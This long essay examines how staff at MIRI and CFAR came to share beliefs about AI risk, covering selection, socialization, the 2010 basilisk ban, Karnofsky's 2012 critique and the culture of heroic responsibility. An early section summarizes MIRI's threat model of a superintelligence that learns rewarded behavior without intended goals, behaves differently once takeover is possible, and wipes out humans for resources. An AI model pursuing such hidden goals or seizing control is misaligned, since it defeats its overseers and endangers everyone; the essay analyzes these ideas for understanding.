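# Belief convergence and internal culture at MIRI and neighboring rationalist organizations

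## MIRI, CFAR and the ways a group comes to agree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and campaigns against building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. In May 2026 MIRI's *Team* page listed 26 leaders and employees, ten of them in communications, writing or outreach.

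In *The Problem*, a long public statement of MIRI's case, the organization's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and aggressively. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) used a forum post with the same title to give away a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting."

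MIRI's public estimates are unusually high and vary unusually little. Many people outside MIRI share its worry, but their estimates tend to be lower or much vaguer. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who once suggested 10% within twenty years and later said more than 50%. It also cites Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI and gave a range of 10% to 90%.

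An outsider deciding how much to fear AI might want to count this agreement as evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on how people came to agree. Twenty people who each checked an argument and found it sound are stronger evidence than twenty people who were hired because they already believed it.

### What MIRI argues

MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the level of a human expert, because computers run faster than brains, are easier to expand, and can help improve AI. To finish long projects, a system has to keep working toward an outcome despite obstacles, so MIRI expects superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity) to pursue goals, whether or not it has anything like human desires. Developers cannot at present choose those goals. They grow a neural network by rewarding its behavior, and the network can learn the behavior without acquiring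 the intended goal, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who like junk food. More resources and fewer rivals help with nearly any goal. Humans need those resources and could build a rival system, so an AI with the wrong goals and far greater abilities would wipe them out, even without malice. Tests on weaker systems offer limited reassurance, because an AI with no chance of taking over is in a different position from one that has the chance, and no one would survive a mistake with the second kind to learn from it. MIRI concludes that governments should ban the development of superintelligence worldwide until scientists agree that they can do it safely. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, a one-page version of the case, adds that governments should promptly build an "off switch," meaning the legal and technical machinery to enforce such a ban.

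The claim is about superintelligence built with something like present methods. MIRI thinks safer designs are possible in principle, and it wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence (MIRI, 2024).

### Four routes to agreement

The explanation most flattering to MIRI is that its arguments are good. Mathematicians agree that there are infinitely many primes because each of them can follow the proof. If MIRI's staff agree for the same reason, people with no ties to the institute who study the same material should reach similar estimates, and staff should be able to name the argument that moved them. Yudkowsky started the institute to bring smarter-than-human AI about faster, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. By MIRI's account, he dropped that assumption when he first looked closely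 at the problem. His conclusion undermined his own reason for founding the institute, which is some evidence that reasoning changed his mind. But this is only one person's change of mind, and the people who joined later found the conclusion already in place.

Selection is agreement that arises because people who already hold a view join, get hired or stay. Members of a vegetarian society agree about meat because people who like eating it don't join. Evidence of selection would come from what people believed before they arrived. If new hires already expected catastrophe when they interviewed, they didn't learn to expect it by working there. Departures matter too, since a group can become more uniform simply because its optimists quit. In the 2024 update, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described the staff in a way that fits selection fairly well, as people "who share a loose set of intuitions"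 about the challenges of smarter-than-human AI and who have teamed up to work on them. Most nonprofits hire people who believe in the mission, and good judgment about AI might lead a person both to adopt MIRI's view and to work there. Still, when belief is close to a condition of joining, the number of staff who hold the view is weak evidence that it is correct.

A group can also come to agree through socialization, in which members adopt its views by living and working in it. Suppose a recruit thinks human-level AI is forty years off, shares an office and a house with people who say ten, and after a year says twenty without having heard a new argument. To detect this, we would want records of what people believed when they arrived, and we would look for their views moving toward the group's the longer they stayed and perhaps back after they left.

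Socialization is hard to tell apart from persuasion because people who eat lunch together also hear one another's arguments there. It helps to look at a person's independent impression, which is what they would believe from the arguments alone, before adjusting for what others believe. If members' independent impressions vary much more than their final answers, they are treating one another's confidence as evidence, and an outsider who counts how many of them agree will count the same evidence several times.

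Speech rules, finally, are formal or informal limits on what members may say. For example, an employee might put the risk of extinction at 30% but stay silent because staff leave such forecasts to the leadership. The public would then hear only the leadership's estimate of 95%. In such cases the group agrees less than it appears to, and its public statements would differ from what people report in private polls, in anonymous surveys or after they have left.

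In the fall of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any mental work a person can. This is the only internal poll MIRI has published, and it did not cover how dangerous AGI would be. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most answers clustered below ten years, with a single outlier at 52 that a reader of MIRI's public writing would probably not have expected.

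An official statement may not report the views of the whole staff. The figure above 90% is the view of MIRI's research leadership, and *The Problem* gives no figure for the staff as a whole. Employees do sometimes speak for themselves. In the comments on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), one labeled an answer as closer to "opinion of an employee" than to the institute's position, and added that they could not speak for Soares, Yudkowsky or Bourgon. Such caveats are common in workplaces, and this one is evidence against a blanket ban on personal opinions. It also suggests how the views of a few senior people can come to be taken for those of the whole institute.

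In practice, the four routes overlap. Someone might read Yudkowsky's essays at nineteen, find them convincing, move to Berkeley to be around like-minded people, and take a job at MIRI at twenty-five. I doubt that anyone, including that person, could say how much of the resulting belief came from the essays and how much from the people.

### MIRI, CFAR and their neighbors

Those essays are the Sequences, which Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning and AI between 2006 and 2009. The forum LessWrong grew up around them, and its readers became the rationalist community, a loose network with a large hub in Berkeley. Joshua Fox, who first came across the institute in 2005, argued in *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that all this had been highly successful as a tactic for recruiting committed researchers and organizers, but a distraction as a strategy against AI risk. The tactic matters more for the question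 of agreement, because the same essays taught people a way of thinking, made the case about AI, and led some of them to the institute making that case.

MIRI began running rationality training camps in 2011 and spun this work off as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR's name first appeared in a MIRI progress report. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry names four founders, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. CFAR taught reasoning techniques at residential workshops of four and a half days, with classes by day and conversation into the evening.

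CFAR counts about sixty retreats between 2012 and 2020. It then went quiet for about five years. CFAR writes on its *About* (2025) page that it had "declared narrative bankruptcy." It resumed workshops in November 2025 and scheduled another for autumn 2026.

MIRI did research on AI, and CFAR taught people to think. People who worked there disagree about how separate the two organizations were in practice.

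Duncan Sabien, who spent about three years at each of MIRI and CFAR, argued in October 2021 that outsiders badly underestimated how separate the two were. He acknowledged that they had offices side by side for many years, with a shared lunch table in the middle, and that some people, including Salamon, worked for both. CFAR ran certain programs on MIRI's behalf. Most MIRI staff had attended a CFAR workshop, and most had done at least one "debugging" session with a CFAR employee. "Debugging" is the community's word for a conversation that helps someone find and fix a problem in their own thinking or motivation. But he denied that the two organizations shared a culture, a plan or a pool of ideas. He said that a typical employee of one rarely dealt with a typical employee of the other, and that their rules about confidential information were extremely different.

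Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, mostly agreed, especially about the organizational structure, but thought Sabien had overstated the case. He wrote that the lunch table alone was almost enough to make contact between typical employees frequent, and that MIRI researchers had more than once tried Circling, a group conversation exercise popular at CFAR, at their own retreats. Sabien answered that more than half of MIRI's staff almost never ate there. Salamon, however, accepted another commenter's guess that CFAR had for a few years been about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, though she said this had since stopped. Sabien thought CFAR had played that role mainly from 2018 to 2020 and that most of its effort before then had gone elsewhere.

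I find these accounts easier to reconcile than the people who wrote them did. Two organizations can run on different rules while one supplies the other with recruits and trains its staff. Selection and socialization require only the kind of contact that Sabien conceded. But his warning matters for how we read testimony, because a complaint about a CFAR workshop is poor evidence of what happened among MIRI's researchers, and vice versa.

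People sometimes conflate MIRI and CFAR with Leverage Research, a separate Bay Area organization active from 2011. Sabien objected to this. Leverage is relevant here mainly because Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of her experiences there in 2021. Her account encouraged Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, to write *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, the best known of that year's critical accounts by former members.

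### MIRI's strategies since 2000

MIRI has changed its plan several times. The dates below come mostly from MIRI's 2024 update.

- **2000:** speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.
- **About 2003:** work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky then called it the "Friendly AI problem."
- **About 2006 to 2012:** build communities concerned with reasoning and with threats to humanity's survival, the rationalist community among them.
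- **2013:** do mathematical research on the foundations of reasoning agents, and help the young alignment field outside MIRI get started.
- **2017 to 2020:** pursue new research with much more engineering in it, largely in private. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the policy of keeping results undisclosed by default to 2018. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the effort had "largely failed."
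- **2023 on:** put policy and public communication first, with research continuing behind them.

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI had no main program and was looking for one.

Bourgon wrote in the same update that if an old MIRI belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, the institute should just ditch it. MIRI has done this with its strategies, as the list shows, but the belief that misaligned superintelligence would be a catastrophe has survived every change of plan since about 2003. We should expect that if the belief is true, but also if the people who doubt it never join.

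The latest turn did produce some open disagreement. Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, did not dispute the danger, but she argued in a footnote to the announcement that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run and should remain a substantial focus.

### The people who recur

Yudkowsky has been at MIRI from the start and is a senior research fellow. He became chair of the board in 2023, which MIRI said reflected the influence his views already had on its direction. Soares, a former Google engineer, was executive director from 2015 to 2023 and has been president since. Bourgon joined in 2012, according to MIRI's *Malo Bourgon* page, and became chief operating officer, then chief executive in 2023. The three disagree enough about which technical research is most promising that the board gave each of them his own budget for it in 2023. Rob Bensinger works in communications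 and helped write the 2023 announcement of the new leadership. Bourgon thanked him and other colleagues for their thoughts on the 2024 update.

Timelines Wiki lists Michael Vassar as MIRI's president from 2009 to 2012. His term overlapped with that of Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, whom the wiki credits with making the institute more professional.

Salamon is the main link between the two organizations. She joined the rationalist and AI safety world in 2008, co-founded CFAR in 2012, became its president in 2016 and sits on MIRI's board. She has written that Vassar taught her a lot about rationality in her first years there, and that he helped change her mind about CFAR's methods in 2020. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so her account covers the end of the mathematical period and the beginning of the private one.

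## 2000–2012: the founder and the community around him

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the institute, and he had attended neither high school nor college. By about 2003, according to MIRI, he had shifted from trying to hasten smarter-than-human AI to trying to make it safe. Pressure from colleagues probably doesn't explain the change, since the institute existed to hasten such AI. Social influence is harder to rule out for the people who came after him, because many of them encountered the argument in his writing.

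He wrote most of that prose for the blog Overcoming Bias, where he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers in November 2006. In March 2009, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry, he reused his old posts as the new site's first content, sorting them into "sequences" to be read in order.

The Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* that it had spent twelve years largely on movement-building, through LessWrong, a conference called the Singularity Summit, and other programs. It also brought visiting fellows to Berkeley, partly to find people for useful roles. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a critique called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One commenter on it, who had offered to help run the institute, wrote that staff scored fellows on an internal points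 system. Fellows reportedly earned points for conference papers and for karma, the votes that LessWrong users give one another's posts, but the only administrative work that counted was cleaning the house and giving people rides. If the commenter is right, the institute was choosing among potential colleagues partly by how much the founder's readers liked them.

### Learning a subject from one author

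People who learn a subject from the same author tend to share his mistakes as well as his insights. If a step in the argument is wrong and hard to spot, most readers will miss it, so consulting more of them will not help much.

The problem gets worse when readers then become more confident because other readers agree with them. *A potential problem with group epistemics*, a post on a personal site, describes the error as failing to account for the evidence that other people's beliefs share with one's own. The error can be large. In a made-up example, Alice starts at even odds that AI will be catastrophic, reads the Sequences, and moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. Her friend Bob has read the same essays and also says 4 to 1. If Alice treats Bob's opinion as fresh evidence of equal strength, she multiplies the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. Another friend who has read the essays and agrees takes her to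 98%, even though all three opinions rest on the same essays, which justify only 80%.

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update made a similar complaint about alignment research. The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar basic assumptions, and compared them to the nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether. The commenter therefore saw their shared failure as only weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. The commenter greatly admired the Sequences but thought Yudkowsky had got some key assumptions wrong.

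Readers of the Sequences did not always come to agree with the institute about AI. Karnofsky had read the vast majority of the essays and disagreed with very little in them, yet he found the institute's case about AI wrong and poorly argued. He did not go to work there, so a survey of its staff would have missed him, along with everyone else who liked the essays on reasoning but did not accept the conclusion about AI.

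### Yudkowsky's warnings about groups

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. In December 2007 he wrote several essays on how groups go wrong, which became part of the Sequences. His readers therefore got these warnings from the same person who was making the case about AI.

In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts toward cultishness unless its members constantly resist it. He compared this effort to running an air conditioner, since a cool house warms up again once the power goes off. He thought that having a good cause did not protect a group, and neither did calling that cause "rationality." He also thought people should ask how much cultishness a group has and where, rather than whether it is a cult. For example, they could ask whether a scientific journal favors papers by famous authors.

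*Lonely Dissent*, from the same month, is about the person who disagrees first. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people who heard everyone else in the room give a plainly wrong answer often went along with it, but they conformed much less when even one other person answered correctly. Yudkowsky concluded that joining a rebellion is easy but starting one takes a rarer kind of courage. He added that people who find it easy to dissent alone should worry about doing it too readily.

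By March 2009 he worried about the opposite problem. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, he recalled a fundraising drive for the institute in which people who had decided not to give explained their reasons in public, while donors mostly kept quiet. He wanted rationalists to learn to voice agreement as well as objections. The advice was reasonable, but a community that followed it would look more united to outsiders even if no one had changed their mind.

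*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) is the most useful of these essays for studying MIRI. In it, Yudkowsky tried to explain why some cults seem to grow more fervent after a prophecy fails or a leader disgraces himself. He suggested that a group could become more fervent even if its individual members did not, because the doubters leave first. The usual explanation is that each believer becomes more committed to avoid admitting a mistake. He took the name from a method of cooling a gas, in which the fastest atoms escape a trap and the average energy of the rest falls.

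Suppose six members of a group put the chance of catastrophe at 20, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, and anyone more than 25 points below the average quits in frustration.

1. The average is 60, so the member at 20 leaves.
2. The average rises to 68. The member at 40 had been close enough to stay, but is now 28 points below the average and leaves too.
3. The remaining four average 75. All of them are within 25 points of it, and the departures stop.

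The group is now 15 points more pessimistic and much more uniform, though no one has changed their mind. Yudkowsky thought that persuasion would then add to the effect, since the undecided members who stay hear arguments from only one side. He suggested that this was why the Ayn Rand Institute had reportedly become more fanatical after many of Rand's followers left with Nathaniel Branden, her former lover. He had also watched a mailing list shift to the political left after a few members insulted its libertarians until most of them quit.

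His remedy was to tolerate dissenters well past the point where throwing them out seems justified, because once the oddest member goes, someone else becomes the oddest. Yudkowsky saw a cost to this, because he found some truth in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's argument that a science makes real progress only after its members share a technical language and stop explaining themselves to outsiders. According to a commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example*, Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier, in a book defending rational choice theory.

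These essays are good evidence that Yudkowsky understood the danger, but much weaker evidence that his community avoided it. He made the same point with his analogy of the sign on the house. Two episodes show more directly how he and the institute handled disagreement.

### The 2010 basilisk ban

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that the kind of benevolent superintelligence Yudkowsky hoped to see built might commit itself to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reduce them.

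This sounds pointless, because punishing people afterward can't change what they did. Roko answered this objection with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal under which two agents can sometimes cooperate without any contact if each knows how the other reasons. If people could predict what the AI would do, its threat might move them to donate before it existed. The threat would mainly affect people who had thought about it, so reading the argument supposedly put them at risk. The argument became known as "Roko's basilisk," after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

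Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in a reply written partly in capital letters. He then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years. He wrote at the time that he wanted to spare readers nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail.

The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* entry reproduces Yudkowsky's later explanation from Reddit. He called his outburst very foolish and said he had never believed Roko's argument. He said he was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly posted it on the internet. Yudkowsky considered the post an infohazard, information that can cause harm by spreading. He feared that someone might repair the argument, and he saw no reason to leave it up because no version of it could do a reader any good. This explanation is compatible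 with what he wrote in 2010, though few people would have inferred it from the capital letters he used then.

The evidence suggests that LessWrong's users did not believe in the basilisk, although many outsiders took the ban as proof that they did. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post written after the ban had ended, other users promptly rejected the argument even though it used Yudkowsky's own decision theory. Roko himself had offered it as an objection to Yudkowsky's plans, and said he was on the side of a mob with pitchforks storming the institute. The post and the Alignment Forum entry both come from inside the community, and the entry concedes that the ban made good information hard to collect. But it also points out that the critics who alleged widespread belief cited no evidence beyond the moderation itself.

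The community did fairly well on independence of belief and badly on open discussion. The founder banned a topic for years because of a danger that he alone had judged serious enough to justify this, and the people best placed to correct the rumors couldn't do so on their own forum. The ban also hid how many users disagreed with Roko, and outsiders attributed to the community a belief that most members seem never to have held.

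### Karnofsky's critique and the institute's replies

The second test came from Karnofsky, who in 2012 was GiveWell's co-executive director. Supporters of the institute had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. He declined to recommend it and argued that withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating would.

Karnofsky had three main objections to its case about AI.

- **Untested plans fail.** Even if a hundred brilliant people had checked a "Friendly" AI's design, he put the chance of disaster above 90% once someone switched it on, because complex plans usually fail without feedback.
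- **AI could be a tool.** Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't pursue a goal of its own. Karnofsky thought that general AI could work the same way, and that the institute had simply assumed it would be an agent, a system that acts on its own conclusions.
- **The scenario was too specific.** Specialized AI might change the world beyond recognition before general AI arrived, for example, or programmers might build in friendliness simply by making an AI useful. For one reason or another, he thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

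His criticisms of the organization are more relevant to how its members came to agree. He wrote that its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, and that he had seen no compelling evidence for this, such as successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations. He thought this belief was harmful. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, the institute seemed to blame the outsiders' inferior rationality instead of reexamining the arguments. He also thought it was "too selective (in terms of looking for people who share its preconceptions)" in deciding whom to hire and whose criticism to take seriously. If he was right, this selection left little disagreement within the institute, and its members could easily explain away any disagreement from outside.

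He also objected to the 2009 theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He thought the institute had never properly explained the theft in public.

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, who had read a draft, replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In the comments he described better financial controls and other reforms. He said that when he first phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him no one there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky commented that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization. Few directors and founders are this frank in front of their donors. Karnofsky considered Muehlhauser's response a significant point in the institute's favor.

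They conceded much less on AI. Yudkowsky answered the second objection at length, arguing that an AI that only recommends plans is also dangerous if people cannot check the plans, and that making one safe would take much the same expertise. Muehlhauser admitted that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, though he still thought them more rational than most people. He quoted the complaint about selective hiring but did not answer it, and instead discussed what "rational" means.

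By December 2012 the institute was announcing its biggest shift in six years. Singularity University had bought the Summit, CFAR had taken over rationality training, and the years of movement-building were ending. Karnofsky's critique can't explain much of this shift, since he had noted in May that the training group was already splitting off. He kept talking to the institute, and Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking its leaders who was doing what.

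The institute could listen to a hostile reviewer and admit serious failures, but the failures it admitted were in management. Perhaps its leaders had better answers about AI than about bookkeeping. It is also easier to admit that your accounts were a mess than that your life's work rests on a mistake.

### Was Yudkowsky's authority charismatic?

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished charismatic authority, which people obey because they see exceptional gifts in a leader, from authority that rests on tradition or on rules and offices. Critics who call the rationalist community a cult usually have something like charismatic authority in mind, but the concept only partly fits Yudkowsky.

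Some people saw Yudkowsky as exceptionally gifted. Karnofsky thought that fans of the Sequences credited him with superior rationality simply because the writing seemed insightful. Yudkowsky also had admirers outside the community. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, telling other developers that they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says."

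Yudkowsky's standing did not come from a formal position either. He had no academic credentials, and he left others to run the institute. In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser, Bourgon and a colleague were handling administration while Yudkowsky set out the open research problems.

Evidence that people obeyed Yudkowsky is harder to find. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) describes him as having little interest in leading a cult. He has stayed out of community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and rarely tells his fans to do anything beyond reading his fiction. The basilisk ban is the clearest order he gave in these years, but he enforced it as the site's moderator, so his authority came from his office. His willingness to hand over control also fits poorly with Weber's account. One commenter on Karnofsky's critique was amazed that the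 institute had let Muehlhauser, an untrained intern with almost no outside status, run it.

Weber also thought that charismatic leaders have to keep proving their gifts or lose their following. Karnofsky asked for this kind of proof when he asked for achievements, and Ben Garfinkel later looked for similar proof in Yudkowsky's forecasting record. But a prediction of human extinction can't be confirmed before it happens, so readers had to judge Yudkowsky's arguments, or Yudkowsky himself, without that proof.

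Deference about beliefs remains, and it is the part of charisma that matters most for agreement about AI. A person can ignore every practical instruction Yudkowsky gives and still adopt his probability of doom, without any ambition on his part. Several people told Asterisk that the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult, and according to the article, the readers the Sequences attract often want an authority they can trust. Taylor's 2021 account includes anecdotes of such deference at MIRI.

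Deference to one founder explains less of the convergence in the wider field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the broader AI safety community produces and spreads its beliefs, looking at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It finds that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that researchers working outside universities escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Neither shows that the resulting beliefs are false, since mainstream sciences also train their own recruits and judge their own papers.

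Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job at an AI company. There she reads safety research from the same forums in her spare time, and she could do all of this without having heard of Yudkowsky.

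## 2009–2017: the duty to save the world

A person can accept an argument about AI without feeling obliged to act on it. Yudkowsky also taught that people owe the world a great deal, partly through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published online in installments from 2010 to 2015. Its Harry already knows a lot of science when he arrives at Hogwarts.

In chapter 75, Harry and Hermione argue about school bullies. Hermione says she would have done the responsible thing by telling Professor McGonagall and letting her take care of it. Harry describes another kind of responsibility, which he calls heroic: "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." He argues that telling a teacher isn't enough, because the teacher may fail and the bullies may beat up another girl. He also rejects following the rules or trying your best as an excuse.

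LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* entry defines the idea as a responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it onto others. Some early readers took Harry less literally. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quoted one who thought responsibility refers to "what you are willing to do about it," regardless of who is at fault. A LessWrong commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had often said he did not necessarily endorse what Harry says.

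The novel dramatized an argument Yudkowsky had already made in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), where he distinguished setting out to make an effort from setting out to win. Someone who only wants to have tried can brainstorm for a few minutes, reject every idea, say "oh well," and feel they did their part. Yudkowsky wanted people to intend to solve the problem while staying fully aware of all the reasons they would probably fail. People in the community call this "actually trying." Yudkowsky warned that it was painful and belonged to "very special occasions," and recalled that one desperate, failed effort had wrecked him for two days.

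In the same essay he said he did not know how to put a probability on humanity's survival, so his sense of duty came well before MIRI's leaders were publishing estimates of catastrophe above 90%. He also called building a Friendly AI impossible, in the sense that no one could see how to do it, and told readers to be very suspicious of any solution that seemed to need only ordinary effort. This may be sound advice about a hard problem, but it also lets a reader dismiss an outsider's proposal for looking too easy, without finding the mistake in it.

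### What an hour is worth

Salamon spoke at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit on what she called "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" of how much it matters to know what matters. According to The New Atlantis, she argued that people act from roles rather than goals, for example spending four years in medical school because they like the idea of being a doctor, without first comparing salaries. The magazine's reporter was unconvinced and wondered whether Salamon herself spoke at conferences purely to maximize her finances.

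A person who drops roles and reasons only from the goal of saving lives can come to see time away from work as lives lost. The standard tool is expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If 8 billion lives depend on humanity's survival and one researcher's career raises the chance of survival by one in a million, that career is worth 8,000 expected lives. Over forty years at 2,000 hours a year, each hour is worth a tenth of a life. A researcher who spends three hours at dinner with old school friends forgoes three-tenths of a life, and one who spends a month wondering whether AI is really dangerous forgoes about 17 lives. Counting future generations makes the loss larger still.

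People in the community did calculate this way, though not always with confidence. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a forum post, assumed a 10% risk from AI and supposed that a hundred good papers, at about $100,000 each, would persuade the 30% of researchers who did not yet take safety seriously. It concluded that a dollar spent on such papers would save a little over two lives. The author found the figure so enormous that they were "instantly suspicious of the model." The calculation did contain an error, which was easy to miss because no one had any idea what the answer should be. With 7 billion people alive, those inputs give 21 lives per dollar, about ten times the post's figure.

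The one-in-a-million figure has the same problem. Nobody has measured it, and nobody could tell from experience whether the true figure was one in a billion. If it was, the whole career would be worth eight lives and the loss from the dinner would be negligible.

The calculation also assumes that the work helps. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the researcher's plan raises the odds of survival by one in a million and a 40% chance that it lowers them by the same amount. The career would then save an expected 1,600 lives instead of 8,000. If a month of rethinking raises the chance of having the right plan from 60% to 65%, that number rises to 2,400. The month of rethinking adds 800 expected lives, while the work skipped that month would have added about five.

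So when expected-value reasoning includes the possibility of doing harm, it can make doubt seem well worthwhile. MIRI's reversal of its founding plan makes that possibility hard to ignore. The numbers are invented whether or not the calculation includes harm, but stopping to check seems irresponsible only when harm is left out.

### Could urgency make people agree?

Someone who believes the first version has less time to re-examine premises. A colleague who keeps reopening the question of whether AI will be catastrophic seems to be holding up the work, even if they are right. Members may also come to think of themselves as people who are saving the world, and concluding that the danger is small would then mean accepting that their years of sacrifice had been for nothing.

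Practical ties could add to this. In notes from an interview with the institute, GiveWell (2011) recorded that the institute's fellows received room and board, and that some also received $1,500 a month. A fellow who fell out with the institute might therefore lose a home as well as a job and friends. The notes don't show that anyone kept quiet for that reason, but disagreeing is easier for people who have somewhere else to live.

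Pressure also reached people who had other careers. In *A discussion of heroic responsibility* (2014), Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse, predicted that commenters would tell her to leave nursing for something with more impact, advice she had heard "hundreds of times." She pointed out that a technology needs to be invented only once, while a nurse has to care for patients over and over. She doubted that anyone could be heroic about such repeated work without turning to its root causes and giving up nursing. If people like her took the advice, the community would have fewer members with colleagues, income and standing outside it.

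There is a good case that heroic responsibility should have the opposite effect and make the members of a group argue constantly. Harry tells Hermione not to rely on the teacher in charge, and a MIRI researcher who took this seriously would not rely on Yudkowsky either. If his plan were wrong, the researcher would be at fault for going along with it.

People who accept heroic responsibility might argue mostly about methods. Harry and Hermione disagree over who should stop the bullies, but neither doubts that someone should. Heroic responsibility gives people a reason to distrust whoever is in charge of a task, but much less reason to ask whether the task needs doing. We would then expect a group of such people to abandon plans readily but keep its basic belief. MIRI has done this, though its belief could also have lasted because it is correct.

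### Soares's case against guilt

Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015 and published much of his advice on motivation that year. In *Replacing guilt*, posted under the username So8res (2015), he observed that many people are motivated mainly by guilt or shame. Some binge-watch television and then work furiously the next day to make up for it, while others feel guilty whenever they stop working before collapsing from exhaustion.

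His remedy in *Not because you should*, another essay in the series, was to stop doing things just because one "should." A friend of his had trouble making herself clean her room, and he suggested that she stop forcing herself. Either she would discover that she didn't mind the mess, or she would notice that she wanted a clean room and clean it willingly. He applied the same test to someone torn between buying ice cream and giving the money to a malaria charity. If the person stops treating the donation as an obligation and still feels uneasy about not helping, they want both things and can weigh one against the other.

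Soares admitted that some people who followed this advice would give in less to social pressure and so do less good. But he expected the world to lose far more from people who turned their own wish to help into a duty and then resented it. Elsewhere in the series he wrote that working yourself ragged is not a virtue, and that the aim is to get the most done over time, which may mean stopping for the day.

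The incoming head of the institute was publicly telling readers to drop their obligations and see what they still cared about, which is strong evidence that MIRI's leaders didn't simply want exhausted and guilty staff. If readers took this advice, some should have found that they didn't care enough about AI risk to work on it, and left. The series would then have reduced pressure on individuals while leaving a more committed group behind.

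Soares dropped the guilt but kept the standard Harry had urged on Hermione, which was to judge success by outcomes. He ended the series by saying that nature will measure us only by what actually happens.

Dropping it may be harder than the essays suggest. *Three types of "should"*, a forum post, traces scrupulosity (a tormenting worry about doing wrong) to adopting another person's morality as binding and feeling forbidden to question it. That morality can feel just like a desire of one's own. A scrupulous person asked whether they really want to spend their life on AI risk may sincerely answer yes, in which case Soares's test would give the wrong result.

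### What people said about living this way

The evidence about how these ideas affected people is testimony, with no controlled comparison between people who took up heroic responsibility and similar people who did not. Much of it concerns effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good that overlaps with the rationalist community, rather than MIRI itself. Taylor, whose 2021 account describes taking on sole responsibility for the outcome, wrote that MIRI and CFAR encouraged people to take their jobs very seriously, and she named both "actually trying" and "heroic responsibility."

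In *Against responsibility* (2017), Ben Hoffman argued that the idea of a duty to save the world was itself the problem. In his view, people try to control whatever they feel responsible for, so people who feel responsible for everything try to control everything. They start to see others as threats to their plans, withhold information that others might misuse, and tell simplified stories meant to produce the right behavior. Hoffman also thought the idea involved double counting. If ten people each take full responsibility for the same 8 billion lives, together they claim responsibility for 80 billion.

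He saw two results among effective altruists. Some made power plays, implicitly claiming a right to deceive people for the greater good. Others fell into "perpetual scrupulosity and anxiety," relieved only when someone told them what to do and how much was enough. He noticed that the anxious people were useful to the ambitious ones by creating a demand for leaders.

Hoffman's argument also suggests how a doctrine of trusting no authority could lead to deference. People who want only the best outcome may decide that someone else is better placed to bring it about. It then seems responsible to give that person their money, effort and support. Hoffman added that universal responsibility leaves no one a private perspective, since everyone must judge from the common one. If he was right, members would also struggle to keep an independent impression of the arguments.

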